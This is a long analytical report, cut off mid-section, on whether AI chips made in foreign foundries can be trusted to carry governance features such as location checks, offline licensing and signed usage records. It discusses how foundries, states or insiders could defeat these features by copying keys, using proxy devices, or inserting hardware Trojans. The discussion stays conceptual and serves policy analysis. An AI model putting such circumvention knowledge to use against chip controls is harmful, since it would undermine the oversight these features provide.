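# Whether AI chips made by foreign foundries can credibly carry governance features

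## How an AI chip is made and what a governance feature on it does

An AI accelerator is a processor used to train and run AI models. Most accelerators in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Training a leading model takes large numbers of these chips, and very few companies can make them, so governments and researchers have considered using the chips themselves to enforce rules about AI. Chip functions for this purpose are called governance features, and they might report the chip's location, stop it working when its licence expires, or keep a signed record of what it has computed.

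Suppose a US company adds a location check to its next AI chip. A foundry in Taiwan, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, makes it. A cloud company in Malaysia buys it, and a regulator in Washington relies on the check to learn whether anyone has moved the chip to China. The regulator is the verifier, the party that needs assurance that the feature works. The cloud company is the chip owner, the party subject to the feature. The regulator can ask the designer for the plans and hire experts to read them. But the finished chip is a sealed package of tens of billions of transistors, made in a plant the regulator does not run, and reading the plans will not show whether the foundry followed them.

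### From logic to data centre

The designer's engineers first write the chip's logic as code in a hardware description language. They rarely write all of it, because the designer often licenses blocks such as memory controllers and high-speed links from other firms, sometimes in a form it cannot fully read. Design software then turns the logic into a network of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as logic gates. The foundry or a library supplier usually provides the geometry of these cells. More software places the cells and routes the wires between them, producing a layout file that describes the geometry of every layer of the chip, usually in a format called GDSII. Up to this point, the people who could change the design are the designer's own staff, its contractors, and the firms that supply its software and licensed blocks.

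The designer then sends the layout file to the foundry, which now has the chip's complete geometry. The foundry legitimately has to alter that geometry, adding dummy shapes to keep each layer flat and distorting outlines so that they print as intended. The altered data is used to make a set of masks, the patterned plates through which the foundry prints one layer at a time on many wafers. A wafer is a silicon disc with room for a few dozen of the largest chips. An advanced chip needs several dozen masks and spends months in the plant. Until the chips arrive, the designer sees only the yield figures and measurements that the foundry supplies.

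Testing starts while the chips are still on the wafer. Machines press probes onto the contacts and run test patterns through ports that expose the chip's internals. The tester then blows tiny fuses to switch off faulty parts and permanently set the chip's configuration. Nvidia's H100, for example, has 144 compute units on the silicon, and the main server version ships with 132 of them switched on, so two untampered chips from one wafer can differ. The foundry or a separate test company may do this work. Chips often receive their identity and secret key at this stage too, which makes the test floor a security-sensitive place for any governance feature.

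A packaging plant next mounts the compute silicon beside stacks of fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, joins them through a shared base layer, and seals the result. After a second round of tests, a server manufacturer solders the package to a board and loads the firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip. Freight companies and distributors hold the goods along the way. Installers then put the servers into racks, and the owner physically possesses the chip for years.

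### The security block

Designers usually put the sensitive functions in a security block, the small part of the chip that holds its keys, checks its firmware and runs the governance feature. The core of this block is the root of trust, the circuitry and first instructions. Every other check on the chip depends on the root of trust, but nothing else on the chip checks it. When the chip powers on, the root of trust computes a short digital fingerprint of the firmware and lets the firmware run only after verifying the vendor's signature on that fingerprint.

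Attestation lets an outside party check the chip's firmware. The verifier sends the chip a random number. The security block signs that number, together with the firmware's fingerprint, using a secret key that only this chip should hold. The verifier then checks the signature against the vendor's certificates and compares the fingerprint with a list of known good ones.

Nvidia already offers attestation commercially through Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data centres. According to Nvidia, a program on the server collects measurements from the GPU, which signs them with certificates stored on the device. A remote service compares them with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. Attestation works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the two newest generations, but not on the older Hopper chips.

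A pass is good evidence about firmware and poor evidence about transistors. If someone at the plant had altered a circuit that the firmware relies on, and had left the firmware and the key alone, the fingerprint would still match and the service would still return a pass. (Engineers call a malicious change to a chip's circuitry a hardware Trojan.)

### Four governance features

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, describes the main proposals, drawing on a 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

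Location verification, the feature in the example above, can work by timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the round trip. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply after time *t* puts the chip within a distance *d* ≤ *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A one-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within 150 kilometres, or about 100 if the signal travels through optical fibre, where light is about a third slower. An owner can make the chip look farther away by adding delay, but cannot make it look closer. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. However, the timing only shows that a device holding the key is nearby. If the owner copies the key into a cheap device in Kuala Lumpur,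 that device will pass the check while the accelerator runs in Shenzhen.

A chip with offline licensing works only while it holds a valid licence, which it can check without a network connection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design by the researcher James Petrie in which small blocks across the chip each keep a usage allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation. To stop an owner from using one licence twice, each block generates random numbers that a new licence has to match. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or under half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. The licensor signs licences with a secret key, and the chip needs only the matching public key, which Petrie's design stores in a memory whose contents the masks fix. The public key need not be secret, but the foundry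 prints it, and a foundry that printed a different one could issue licences itself.

Signed usage records would let a verifier check how much computing a chip has done, and perhaps what kind. Nvidia's H100 already collects much of the data these records would need. Ansari, citing an analysis by the research organisation RAND, lists counters on the chip for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic to other chips. Nvidia built them for debugging, and software can reach them through firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against an owner who wants to cheat. A version fit for enforcement still needs research and development. Ansari cites an estimate that this would take a leading chip company 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use.

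Limiting how chips connect could restrict frontier training, which requires thousands of accelerators to exchange data at high speed. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting those links so that a chip exchanges usable data only with chips that hold the right keys. A policy could then cap how many chips join one group. An owner could still run smaller jobs on the same hardware.

All four need intact circuitry in the security block, a key that stays secret, and genuine firmware. Losing any one of these can defeat the feature.

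| Feature | Someone alters the circuitry | A secret key leaks | False firmware runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | The key becomes guessable or readable | A device in a permitted country replies in the chip's place | The firmware exports the key |
| Offline licensing | The chip keeps working without a licence | Anyone with the licensor's key can issue licences | The firmware skips the check or accepts an old licence |
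| Signed usage records | The counter misses some operations | Anyone with the key can sign invented totals | The firmware drops entries before signing |
| Limits on interconnection | The link works without checking the partner | An unapproved chip passes as a group member | The firmware raises the permitted group size |

Governance features differ in how much they depend on firmware and how much on the plant that makes the chip. Petrie's licensing blocks are simple enough to build as fixed circuits, which removes most of the firmware problem and leaves the feature depending mainly on the plant. Other proposals move the check off the accelerator to a separate chip, called a guarantee processor, which someone also has to make.

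### What is in use and what the law may require

Of the four, only location verification has reached the market. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had built an optional program that estimates which country a GPU is in from attestation data and from delays in its traffic with Nvidia's servers. That program has become part of Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The tool already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, about the number O'Gara and colleagues give as an example of what one frontier developer uses for training.

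*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement. It also cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to reliably tell a data centre in Singapore from one across the strait in Johor.

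The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make tracking a legal requirement. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led the House bill in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton led the Senate companion, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026. Its backers then attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, signed off on 3 December. The Act is close to becoming law, but as of 4 December Congress had not released the final text or voted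 on it.

The Chip Security Act might not require any new circuitry on the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March committee text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports. The mechanism may be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would count. It must also use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". A newly designed security block is unlikely to qualify, given development times like those Ansari cites. If the final text keeps this wording, the first rules will probably rely on audits and on the keys and firmware already in Nvidia's chips.

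The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips, though they never put that in writing. Nvidia's November announcement makes his account easy to believe. This dispute was about whether a working chip can report its location, but a regulator also has to know that the chip left the plant as designed.

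### Where the chips come from, and who counts as foreign

At the end of 2026, the plant that makes an AI chip nearly always belongs to TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips and the main accelerators of Google, Amazon and AMD, mostly at its complex in Tainan in southern Taiwan. It also runs a plant in Phoenix, Arizona, where Nvidia and TSMC showed the first American-made Blackwell wafer in October 2025. TSMC does its advanced packaging in Taiwan, so wafers from Phoenix have had to be shipped there to become finished accelerators. Amkor, a packaging company, began building a site in Arizona in October 2025 and planned to start production there in early 2028.

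Samsung is a distant second. It has plants in South Korea and a new one in Taylor, Texas, where it agreed in 2025 to make Tesla's AI6 chip, and it supplies memory for other companies' accelerators. China's largest foundry, SMIC, makes Huawei's Ascend accelerators, mainly in Shanghai. It uses older equipment because export controls prevent it from buying the best machines. The brand on a chip does not always indicate which foundry made it. In 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to analyze them, found silicon made by TSMC in a Huawei Ascend 910B.

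Whether any of these plants is foreign depends on the regulator's country. For a U.S. regulator, the Tainan plant is foreign and the Phoenix plant is domestic, though a Taiwanese company owns it. For a Chinese regulator, the Phoenix plant is foreign, and the worry is that a chip might do more than its maker admits. The Decoder reported that China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors that would give the United States access. Nvidia denies that any exist. Under a treaty that limited AI computing in both countries, the United States would have to rely on features in Huawei chips made in Shanghai, and China on features in Nvidia chips made in Tainan or Phoenix. India and Brazil have no plant that can make a leading accelerator, so every such chip is foreign to their regulators.

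## Deciding whom the feature must withstand and what they could change

A verifier cannot check every transistor on an AI chip against every possible adversary, so it has to decide which ones to guard against. A government that controls the foundry is a bigger problem than a smuggler who would pay for a broken location check, and guarding against the government takes different tests and much more money. Three cases cover most of what a verifier is likely to face.

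### Three cases

In case (a), which adds names to the earlier example, the US Commerce Department relies on a location check in an Nvidia accelerator that TSMC makes in Tainan and a Malaysian cloud company owns. Nvidia falls under US law, so the department can demand the layout file and punish Nvidia for lying about it. The department has much less power over TSMC, the packaging plants and the cloud company.

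In case (b), the United States and China agree to cap the computing each uses to train AI models. Each government verifies the other's accelerators, which TSMC makes for Nvidia and SMIC makes for Huawei, and each has a reason to weaken the features on its own chips. China also worries that American chips are too easy to control. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that when Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about backdoors in July 2025, they cited claims that the H20 chip could track users and be disabled remotely.

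In case (c), a Huawei accelerator made by SMIC keeps signed usage records, and other governments, perhaps Japan's or Brazil's, must decide whether to trust those records. These governments have less leverage than the United States in case (b), because they may have no chips of their own to offer for inspection in return.

The designer is on the verifier's side in case (a) and on the opposing side in case (c). In case (b), it depends on whose chip it is. This changes what an examination can prove. If the regulator trusts Nvidia's layout file, it can trust a chip that matches the file. But if Huawei drew a weakness into the layout, a perfect match would show only that SMIC had reproduced it, so foreign verifiers would have to review the design as well as the silicon.

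### Four adversaries

The foundry as a company has the widest access. It holds the chip's complete geometry, controls the masks and every process step, and often tests the chips. It usually lacks the designer's explanation of what each circuit does, so its engineers would have to work that out, and any of them might disclose the tampering. The foundry would also need an outside accomplice, because TSMC gains nothing from a faulty location check unless somebody tells chip owners how to exploit it.

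A state that compels the foundry gets all of this access and can also use its own intelligence service. It can order packaging plants, test companies and freight firms on its territory to help and keep quiet, so it needs few willing accomplices.

A single insider has access to much less. Foundries divide production among many teams, and machines compare each mask with its design data before anyone prints with it. An engineer who changed part of the circuit pattern would usually need help from whoever runs the next check to avoid being caught. Copying secret keys is easier than changing a circuit, and an insider on the test floor who copies them may not need to change the circuit at all.

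An attacker could alter files in transit between the designer and the foundry, or between the foundry and an outside mask shop. This attacker needs no accomplice in the plant but has to produce a changed layout that still passes the foundry's checks. The designer and the foundry can easily check for changes by each computing a digital fingerprint of the file and comparing the two over a separate channel. But the foundry then makes its own legitimate changes to the geometry, after which the designer's fingerprint no longer matches the file.

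Motive and loss depend on the case:

| Adversary | (a) US feature, TSMC chip | (b) US–China agreement | (c) Chinese chip, foreign verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry as a company | A smuggler's money is small beside Nvidia's orders. TSMC could lose its largest customers. | TSMC has little to gain and the same customers to lose. SMIC has fewer foreign customers to lose. | SMIC may sell more chips if owners can hide their use. It could lose export markets. |
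| State that compels it | Taiwan has little reason to help Chinese buyers and would risk US support. China would first need a hold over the plant. | Each side could gain a hidden reserve of computing. It would lose the agreement and the other side's restraint. | China could hide a training run. Other states would stop believing its records. |
| Single insider | A smuggler or a spy service might pay. The insider risks prison. | Either side might recruit one. The charge could be espionage. | An insider has little reason to weaken the records and might expose others who do, at great personal risk. |
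| Someone who alters files | Chinese intelligence might want smuggled chips to work. It loses little if nobody traces the change. | Either side might plant a hidden off-switch in the other's chips. Discovery could end the agreement. | A foreign service might want to spy through the chips. Discovery would give China grounds to refuse inspections. |

For case (a), the insider and the altered file deserve the most attention, because the company and its government have little motive to undermine the feature. For Chinese chips in cases (b) and (c), the state matters most, and a verifier has to assume that the state can also direct the designer and perhaps the chip owner.

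### One altered chip or thousands

Ansari sorts potential attackers of governance hardware into commercial actors, well-funded non-state groups and nation states. A nation state may have a laboratory that can open a finished chip and edit its wiring, but Ansari considers doing this to thousands of chips economically implausible. Ansari sees a greater danger in a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or manufacture, because it affects a whole production run.

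The number of chips an adversary needs depends on its goal. A secret cluster for training a leading model might take 100,000 accelerators, and the usage limit would have to fail on every one. About 60 of the largest chips fit on a wafer, so 100,000 would take nearly 1,700 wafers even if every chip worked. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two such chips in one package, which doubles the number of wafers. Production on that scale occupies a plant for a noticeable time and leaves many altered chips for an inspector to find.

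Stealing an AI model may require only one altered chip, if that chip sits in the right server and leaks the data passing through it. Developers spread large models over many chips, though, so one chip may yield only part of the model unless it also exposes its links to the others. Extracting a secret key can also take just one chip. If the key is unique to one accelerator, a smuggler can use it to impersonate only that accelerator, but a key shared by a whole product line would let the smuggler impersonate any chip in the line.

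Masks make it harder for an adversary to alter only one chip. If a foundry altered the main set, every chip would have the change, and an inspector could find it in any of them. The foundry could instead make an extra mask or two and use them on a single wafer. It would then have a few dozen altered chips and would need someone in packaging or distribution to steer one to the target.

Most attempts to defeat a governance feature are therefore easier to catch by sampling than espionage is. A regulator who wants to rule out a secret cluster can tolerate missing one altered chip, but random inspection will do little for an AI company that wants to protect its model, because the company cannot tolerate missing any. The regulator can calculate how many chips to open, but the calculation helps only if examiners can recognise an altered chip.

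### Who would have to work together

Adversaries can also collude. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, June 2025), White Paper 46 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes a way to rank groups of colluders. An analyst first names the adversary's intent and the threat that serves it, then finds the stages of a chip's life where the threat is possible. Next, the analyst scores each group from 0 to 10 and decides which stage to protect, given the cost.

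Rekhi and colleagues' first case study concerns an adversary who wants to insert a hardware Trojan into a chip. They say that Trojan circuits can be added only before packaging, so the culprit must be the designer, the integrator who combines the designer's blocks with licensed ones, or the manufacturer. They also call testing critical because, although nobody can insert a Trojan at that stage, a corrupt tester could let bad chips through.

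The scale starts at 10, with all three working together, and the analyst then removes one at a time:

| Colluders | Severity |
|---|---|
| Designer, integrator and manufacturer | 10 |
| Designer and integrator | 8 |
| Integrator and manufacturer | 6 |

Removing the manufacturer lowers the score by 2, and removing the designer lowers it by 4. Rekhi and colleagues say that the scale is relative and does not measure how much worse one group is than another, so the scores only support ranking the groups by danger, with the designer first, the integrator next and the manufacturer last. The designer knows the chip well enough to make a Trojan respond only to a very rare input, which ordinary tests will almost never supply. They argue that the manufacturer has to add hardware to a finished layout, which is easier to notice.

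The scores differ widely across the three cases. If the regulator in case (a) trusts Nvidia and the firms that license blocks to it, the manufacturer is the only possible colluder left. Severity falls with fewer colluders, so TSMC alone must score below 6. For Beijing in case (b), an Nvidia chip scores 8 even if TSMC is honest, because Washington could pressure the designer and the integrator. A Huawei chip in case (b) or (c) scores 10 because one government has authority over the designer, the integrator and the manufacturer.

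This ranking probably understates the threat from the foundry. A manufacturer can sometimes tamper with a chip without adding hardware, by replacing cells or altering transistors. The foundry also often supplies the standard cells, which gives it some influence at the design stage. The score also reflects only what colluders could do, and leaves out the chance that one of them confesses. Rekhi and colleagues reason that more colluders can insert more Trojans, which makes it likelier that at least one Trojan survives inspection, but adding colluders also adds people who might confess.

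The ranking also changes with the adversary's goal. In their second case study, Rekhi and colleagues consider an adversary who wants to steal a design that its owner has locked with secret keys. They treat the manufacturer as a strong adversary on its own, because it has seen designs from many companies, and they call the stage at which someone loads the keys "very security critical". The Trojan study omits that stage because nobody can add a Trojan there, so a verifier who relied on that study alone would leave key loading unguarded.

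### What they could change

In *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), a guide to assurance for military chips, the US National Security Agency (NSA) rates an attack by its cost and its usefulness to the adversary. Cost covers access, technology and investment. It rises as access goes from a single available point to several difficult ones, and as investment goes from minimal resources to a nationally directed priority. Usefulness depends on the value of the effect and on targetability, meaning how well the adversary controls where the attack takes effect. For example, a weak random-number generator in every chip is of little use to a smuggler who cannot predict its output.

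Changes to a chip fall into four broad classes, and they differ a good deal in how easily an examiner can see them.

**Added logic** means extra gates and wires. To add them, the adversary has to understand the surrounding circuit, find room on a crowded chip and change several masks. The additions are on the chip but not in the layout file, so an examiner who strips the chip layer by layer and photographs it with a scanning electron microscope (SEM) has a good chance of finding them. Logic added in the design files is harder to find. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) generated Trojan-like patterns in circuit descriptions as large as those of commercial chips, and leading machine-learning detectors failed to find them. This matters most in cases (b) and (c), where the verifier has to review the other side's design.

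**Replaced cells** keep the expected position and outline but behave differently inside. The adversary needs no free space but must know which cells matter. Saravanan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*, built software that generates such Trojans and tried it on open-source designs of different sizes. They conclude that current detection methods wrongly assume the cells can be trusted. Detecting replaced cells requires images sharp enough to show the inside of a cell. Somebody must also have checked the cell library, because a chip built from a bad library will match its layout file exactly.

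**Altered doping or transistor properties** do not change the wiring. Doping, the addition of small amounts of other elements to silicon, determines how a transistor behaves. Changing it reliably requires close control of the manufacturing process, so the likely attacker is the foundry or a state behind it. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), a study of altered standard cells, cites a 2013 paper on doping-level Trojans, so researchers have known of this class for over a decade. Ordinary images of the metal layers will not show the change. An examiner needs imaging that is sensitive to doping, or electrical tests that happen to exercise the affected circuit.

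An adversary could use **altered read-only firmware** to change the first instructions the security block runs, or a public key stored beside them. Only the stored data differs from the original design, so the physical change can be small. The adversary still has to understand the firmware well enough to weaken it without breaking it. Testers can read out the memory and compare it with the original, but a chip with other alterations could return the original data when read. Photographing the memory avoids that problem if the manufacturing masks fix the memory's contents.

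| Class | Cost to the adversary | Examination most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Added logic | High: space, several masks and knowledge of the circuit | Delayering and SEM images compared with the layout file |
| Replaced cells | Moderate to high: knowledge of which cells matter | Images that resolve the inside of each cell, plus a check of the library |
| Altered doping or transistors | High: control of the process and deep expertise | Imaging that responds to doping, or electrical tests |
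| Altered read-only firmware | Lower: a small physical change, but knowledge of the code | Reading out the memory, and imaging it where possible |

These costs are rough judgements, and no public source gives a figure for any of the classes. A state that directs the designer faces the lowest cost because it can have the weakness built into the layout from the start.

A verifier also has to decide how much of the chip to protect. The NSA guide warns that a simple part can matter as much as a sensitive one. For example, subverting a component that manages power might be catastrophic. An AI chip's security block depends on its power supply, clock and source of random numbers, so the verifier should examine all of these, even if the designer placed them elsewhere on the chip.

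Newer guidance helps only partly. The NSA released a catalogue of threats to custom chips on 25 August 2026. It covers 18 categories of compromise, including design software and licensed blocks, according to *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026). However, Rambus, which sells security designs for chips, notes that the accompanying best-practice guide deals mainly with single chips in their own packages. Multi-chip modules, 3D packaging and firmware fall outside its main scope. A modern AI accelerator has all three or something close to them, so the guide would cover the compute silicon but leave much of the finished product to the verifier's judgement.

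### What has happened at foundries so far

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a foundry has put a Trojan into a commercial chip. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), commissioned by Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, states that hardware Trojans "have not been reported in the wild". No confirmed case appears to have come to light since.

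The best-known allegation, which did not involve a foundry, is Bloomberg Businessweek's 2018 report that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on Supermicro server boards that Apple and Amazon used. All three companies denied it, and nobody has publicly produced a board with such a chip. Rekhi and colleagues nevertheless cite coverage of the story to illustrate how hardware might leak information.

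The clean record is only partly reassuring. Very few people take leading-edge chips apart to look for Trojans, and an intelligence agency that found one might prefer to keep quiet. Rekhi and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Perez and Pagliarini showed that such an attack is possible by inserting a Trojan into a finished layout and demonstrating it in silicon. Until now, a foundry would have gained little by sabotaging a customer's chip, but a treaty that limited computing would give a government a strong reason to try.

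Courts have, however, convicted several insiders. *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (Hong Kong China News Agency, 香港中通社, 2026) gives the fullest account. An engineer left TSMC for the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, which sells chipmaking equipment, and wanted to help his new employer win equipment orders for TSMC's advanced processes. From August 2023, he repeatedly asked former colleagues to open internal files on their work laptops while he photographed the screens. Another TSMC engineer, who was not authorised to use a company database, borrowed an unsuspecting colleague's login and photographed secret material between May 2024 and June 2025. Some of the files concerned TSMC's 2-nanometre process, its most advanced.

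In April 2026, a Taiwanese court sentenced the two men to ten and six years in prison and two other engineers to three and two years. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court rejected the last appeals on 30 July.

Ten days earlier, prosecutors had brought a case with a more direct link to China. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports that they accuse a former deputy manager of copying 21 confidential documents, and that the case grew out of an investigation into an alleged spy network with ties to the Chinese military. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (Chen, 2026) puts the number of indicted former employees at four. The allegations remain unproven.

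These cases show that insiders at the world's most important foundry will break the rules for fairly ordinary reasons, and that they can get around expensive security with a phone and a borrowed password. The copying in the Tokyo Electron case lasted almost two years. But all of these people are accused or convicted of taking information, and none of altering a chip. Changing a mask is harder than photographing a screen, because the change has to get past inspection machines, other engineers and tests of the finished chips. The cases are therefore strong evidence that secret keys would be at risk inside a plant, but weak evidence that one person could insert a Trojan.

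CSIS writes that Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, after US rules had cut it off from the foundry in 2020. TSMC had the complete geometry of those chips and still shipped them. It is unclear from the public record whether TSMC was deceived or failed to ask who the chips were for.

Either way, a verifier should not treat a foundry's customer list as proof of where its chips go. In case (b), 2 million chips would be 20 times the number of GPUs that Nvidia's location tool monitors today, so many that carefully inspecting the declared chips would achieve little. It helps a little that a foundry will struggle to aim a Trojan at a particular user if it does not know who will use the chip.

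### Reputation and state compulsion

Foundries can argue that sabotage would ruin their business. TSMC makes chips for competing companies, and each trusts it to manufacture its most valuable designs faithfully. If a Trojan were proven in one customer's chips, every other customer could start to doubt its own.

Some evidence suggests that buyers avoid products they even suspect of having a backdoor. CSIS cites the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an NSA-backed encryption device that gave the US government access to the keys. European and Asian firms advertised alternatives without this access, and American technology companies lost business. The government had announced the Clipper chip's access, so a secret backdoor would presumably do more damage.

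A foundry's reputation protects customers less when they cannot easily switch to another foundry. According to CSIS, TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips in 2023, and major changes to a chip's design and manufacture typically take two to three years, so Nvidia could not easily move its orders to Samsung after a scandal. Customers also have to discover sabotage before they can punish it, which makes reputation a better safeguard when outsiders regularly open a foundry's chips to inspect them.

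The argument becomes much weaker still if a state compels the foundry, because the company no longer weighs the risk for itself. The government can promise to cover the company's losses, threaten its managers and forbid them to speak. A close parallel is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970, and for decades it sold weakened machines to governments that trusted its name and its Swiss neutrality.

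SMIC is more exposed to this kind of pressure than TSMC. Chinese state funds are among its largest shareholders, most of its revenue comes from Chinese customers, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. SMIC would lose some foreign business if someone caught it tampering, but that loss would be small compared with a strategic advantage in AI, so verifiers in cases (b) and (c) should give its reputation almost no weight. China has reason to be nearly as sceptical of Nvidia and of TSMC's plant in Phoenix, which operates under American law.

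In case (a), the argument from reputation is strong as long as Taiwan governs itself. Taiwan and TSMC both have an interest in making chips without tampering, and the courts have imprisoned people who betrayed the company. A Chinese blockade or occupation would quickly change this, but a regulator who knew when each chip was made could go on trusting the older chips, because the circuits in those that had already left Tainan would stay the same.

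## Making the chip in an accredited domestic plant

The US Defense Department has worried about sabotaged chips for more than twenty years. Its main response has been to have the most sensitive ones made in the United States by companies it has vetted. A regulator in case (a) could likewise ask for an accelerator, or at least its security functions, to be made in a vetted US plant instead of the one in Tainan.

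### What accreditation covers

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency in Sacramento, runs the Trusted Foundry programme. According to DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program*, the agency accredits companies for chip design, mask making, wafer fabrication, later processing, packaging and testing, as well as brokers and firms that pool small orders. A company needs accreditation for each service, so a chip is covered from design to final test only if the buyer uses an accredited supplier at every stage.

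Glum (2024) writes in *Trusted Access to Microelectronics* that the programme accepts only companies that are fully owned and operating in the "Five Eyes" countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Buildings and staff need security clearances. NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024), a briefing for defence engineers, also lists process controls, internal and external audits, and a chain-of-custody record of who held the chips at every step.

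Keeping a chip secret does not require a separate production line, according to the fullest public assessment of trusted production, Coleman (2023), *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*. Victoria Coleman, then the Air Force's chief scientist, chaired the review's panel of 27 experts from government, industry and universities. The panel treats secrecy as a matter of handling data. In its outline of a classified flow, designers work on a classified network, cleared staff watch over the masks and wafers, and packaging takes place in a secured room, but the wafers can go through the same machines as everyone else's.

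DMEA accredits companies rather than individual chips. Its *Microelectronics Trusted Source* (2018), a certificate for the defence contractor BAE Systems, expresses the Defense Department's confidence that the company can deliver trusted goods. The certificate lists the fields it covers and is valid for two years. It shows a verifier that somebody vetted the plant, but provides no information about the silicon in a particular package.

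The Pentagon requires accredited suppliers only for chips designed, made or tailored for a specific military use. Even then, the policy binds the department's own offices and not its contractors, so each office has to write the requirement into its contracts (NDIA 2023). The rule doesn't cover Nvidia accelerators, which are ordinary commercial products, or most of the chips the Pentagon buys.

### How the trusted plants fell behind

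The government once had its own plant. Glum describes a facility that National Semiconductor ran on secured federal land, making chips only for government use. Without commercial customers, it cost too much to run and upgrade, and it eventually closed.

In 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, called for a strategy to secure trusted chips, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The Pentagon and the NSA started the Trusted Foundry programme the next year and hired IBM, which then ran some of the best plants in the world. The first contract lasted ten years. The two sides renewed it in 2014 for up to ten more years, one year at a time, according to a separate Potomac Institute study.

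As early as February 2005, the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers, found that the Defense Department had "no overall vision of its future microelectronics components needs". *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015) quoted that line in testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which had found that the department still relied on IBM alone for advanced chips. The programme had 64 trusted suppliers by August 2014, but only IBM had the leading-edge processes the department needed, and the department's strategy did not address the risk of losing IBM as a supplier.

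Two months later, IBM announced that it was giving up its plants. They were doing so badly that IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take them, as Coleman's panel notes. The transfer closed in July 2015, and Mak told Congress that the department had no near-term alternative. The transfer also created an ownership problem, because GlobalFoundries had major investors in the United Arab Emirates. The US committee that reviews foreign investments cleared the deal on the condition that a proxy board of approved American citizens oversee the trusted work.

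GlobalFoundries decided in 2018 to stop developing processes finer than 12 nanometres. Process names no longer match any real dimension, but a smaller number means a newer and denser process. The trusted programme also went no finer than 12 nanometres. DMEA accredited the 12-nanometre process on 31 March 2023, about five years after GlobalFoundries brought it to market. By then TSMC was already making chips at 3 nanometres.

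The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) notes that if the Pentagon had set out to build its own AI chip around 2018, its security rules would have limited it to a 90-nanometre process, technology from the early 2000s.

The programme has been fairly cheap. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) shows a Trusted Foundry line of $49 million for 2016 and a request for $87 million for 2018. I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract* reports the latest and largest deal, the third ten-year contract in the series. By comparison, Mak said in 2015 that a leading-edge plant cost several billion dollars to build and could cost several billion more to operate. The Pentagon has been paying for access to another company's plant, and it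 gets whatever process that company's commercial customers will support.

### Checking the records instead of the staff

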